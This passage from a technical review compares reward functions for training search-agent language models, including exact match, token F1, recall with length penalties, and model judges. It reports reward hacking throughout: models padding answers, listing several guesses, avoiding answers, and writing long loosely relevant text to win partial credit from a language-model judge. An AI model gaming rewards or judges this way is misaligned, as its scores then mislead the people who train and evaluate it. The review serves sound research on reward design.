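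Sun, Qiao and colleagues report the same behaviour with a reward they call "exact match". In early experiments, their models wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one, so the researchers switched to F1. A reward that requires the whole answer to match the reference would not favour long answers. The original reward therefore almost certainly checked whether the answer contained the reference, or something close to it, which makes the finding evidence against containment. The paper doesn't say that it used containment, and it defines exact match as identity when it describes its evaluation.

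Training on strict exact match has the opposite effect on length. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that answers averaged 2.42 in length under exact match and 2.85 under F1, presumably counted in words or tokens. The difference is small, but it is consistent with how F1 is calculated, because a model can sometimes score higher by listing two guesses than by choosing one.

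Token recall has the same weakness as containment. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, used it as a reward, and their model learned to add a lot of irrelevant information. They then subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = recall − 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)).

The penalty can't fall below 0 or rise above 0.8. With a two-word reference, an answer of up to 16 words receives no penalty, so it can list eight two-word names. Even a 256-word answer that includes the reference scores 0.2, while a short wrong answer with no matching words scores 0. The model wrote shorter answers under this rule but still listed candidates within the limit. A stricter penalty would leave less room for lists but would also penalise full-sentence answers, as F1 does.

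### When the model stops answering

Xu and colleagues repeated the Search-R1 training with different rewards and found that training with F1 was less stable than with exact match. At times the overall score fell sharply, along with the share of questions the model answered, while accuracy on answered questions stayed about the same. They call this answer avoidance and attribute it to missing and wrong answers both earning 0, which lets the model skip the work of answering.

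They repaired it with two small penalties:

reward = F1 − 0.1 (if the model made no search) − 0.1 (if it gave no answer).

After searching, a model can still earn 0 for a wrong answer but now earns −0.1 for giving no answer. The next table gives averages over seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, token F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
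| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Plain F1 training produced the lowest scores, even on F1. With the penalties, F1 training overtook exact match training on both measures, though for the 7B model the lead in exact match was only 0.7 points. Xu and colleagues did not report exact match training with the same penalties, so these results don't show whether F1 or the penalties produced the lead.

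Their explanation is also incomplete. Exact match, too, gives 0 for both silence and error, yet training with it was more stable. F1 gives a model more reason to answer than exact match does, because wrong answers often earn partial credit. Silence never earns more than an attempt under either score, and the reward fell when the model stopped answering, so the collapse was a failure of training rather than a way to get a high F1 score.

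Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that a fixed penalty on search calls made their model avoid necessary searches, and training collapsed at around step 250. Their final method still uses F1 to reward answers, but it penalises searches only on questions where the model has shown it can manage with fewer.

Scoring errors can lead a model to decline to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) trains models to abstain when they are unsure. When a simple rule-based program checked its answers, the model abstained on the vast majority of questions, which did not happen when a language model checked them. The rule-based checker led to fewer false answers (3.6%, compared with 19.4%) but a much lower overall truthfulness score (−3.6, compared with 37.2).

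A low capture rate could explain this. Suppose that, as in CRAG, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right 70% of the time should answer, since it scores 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 on average. But if the rule accepts only 60% of its correct answers, just 42% of its answers count as correct, and its average falls to 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16. Abstaining then maximises the reward, although the model would answer most questions correctly. The fault would lie in the score, and a larger penalty for errors would make it worse.

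### When almost every attempt scores 0

Exact match can also be a poor reward because it is so often 0. In a common training method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same question. The method takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the rewards are equal, as when every attempt scores 0, the model learns nothing from the question.

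The table applies this to five possible answers to the question of where One Direction are from, with "London, England" as the reference.

| Attempt | Exact match | Effect on training | Token F1 | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Direction are from London, England | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Manchester, England | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Dublin | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Ireland | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
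| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

Exact match provides no training signal here. F1 gives the correct sentence a higher score than an empty answer, but it gives the wrong city the same score as the correct sentence. Partial credit can therefore speed up learning while also reinforcing some wrong answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested three rewards on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model than those in the earlier studies. The third reward was F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers that shared no word with the reference. They trained the model three times with each reward on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four steps. The first column of results shows the average exact match on seven benchmarks, using each run's best checkpoint from the first 180 training steps. The second shows the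 share of attempts at multi-step questions that ended without an answer.

| Reward in training | Exact match (%) | Attempts without an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1 | 22.8 |
| F1 | 30.5 | 12.7 |
| F1 with a floor | 30.7 | 5.0 |

All three rewards improved on the untrained model, which scored 9.2%. Training on exact match gave the lowest score in all three sets of runs, even though the test also used exact match. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would come last all three times with a probability of 1/27, or about 4%. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact match model was slightly more accurate than the other two. Its main problem was that it often ran out of space before answering.

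Jayadas and colleagues suggest that too many groups of attempts received only zero rewards. At the start of training, about 4.5% of attempts were exact matches. With five attempts per question, all five would fail about 0.955⁵ = 79% of the time, or more often if some questions are harder than others. With 16 attempts, that falls to 48%, so a larger group might help as much as a different reward. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so their explanation remains untested. One exact match run improved late and finished at 31.8%, above the F1-with-a-floor run with the same random seed, so exact match may simply be slower to train.

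Plain F1 did not lead to answer avoidance in this study. It outperformed exact match as a reward here and in *R1-Searcher*, but did worse in the study by Xu and colleagues. Jayadas and colleagues describe the *R1-Searcher* comparison as a single run per reward. Nobody has established what triggers the collapse. These mixed results are weak evidence about which score measures answers better, because an accurate score can be a poor reward if the model almost never earns it, and a less accurate one can work well if it separates bad attempts from worse ones.

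A rising reward does not prove that answers are getting better. F1 with a floor, for example, rewards wrong answers if they are well formed. In one set of runs, it had the highest peak training reward, 0.358 compared with 0.314 for plain F1, but a lower peak rate of exact matches, 20.5% compared with 21.9%.

### Model judges as rewards

A model judge can reward a correct answer in any wording. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a 7B model to search the live web, first with F1 as the reward and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Training with the judge gave substantially better results on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, including the four central ones. This was one of four changes that together raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.1%. Adding a small reward for finished but wrong answers made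 almost no difference, so this system didn't need an extra incentive to answer.

A stronger Gemini model graded the test, and the two judges agreed on 97.6% of answers. This suggests that the cheaper judge used in training is reliable, but any error the two share would raise both the reward and the test score. Wan and colleagues checked 100 test verdicts by hand and found strong agreement. Wu and colleagues also found that training with a judge worked better, scoring 34.7 points higher than plain recall and 19.5 points higher than recall with the length penalty. However, the same Qwen 72B model apparently supplied the rewards and graded the test, so the size of those gains is less certain.

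Models can exploit judges too. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) rewards an agent for mentioning the right people, places and things in its reasoning. When a language model checked for these names, the agent learned to earn partial credit by writing long, loosely relevant passages that didn't contain them. The paper returned to exact string matching for this reward. Finding a known name in a long text is a different task from judging a short final answer, but the result shows that a judge's leniency towards plausible text can become a serious problem once a model is trained on the judge's scores.

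Some researchers combine the two kinds of reward. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) uses GPT-OSS-120B to judge correctness and adds token F1 to keep answers short, because the judge would also accept overly long explanations. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, instead have a judge grade each answer on five levels from 0 to 1, then subtract points for repetition and for leaving out a final answer in the required format. Like F1, this grading gives the model partial credit, but for meaning instead of shared words.
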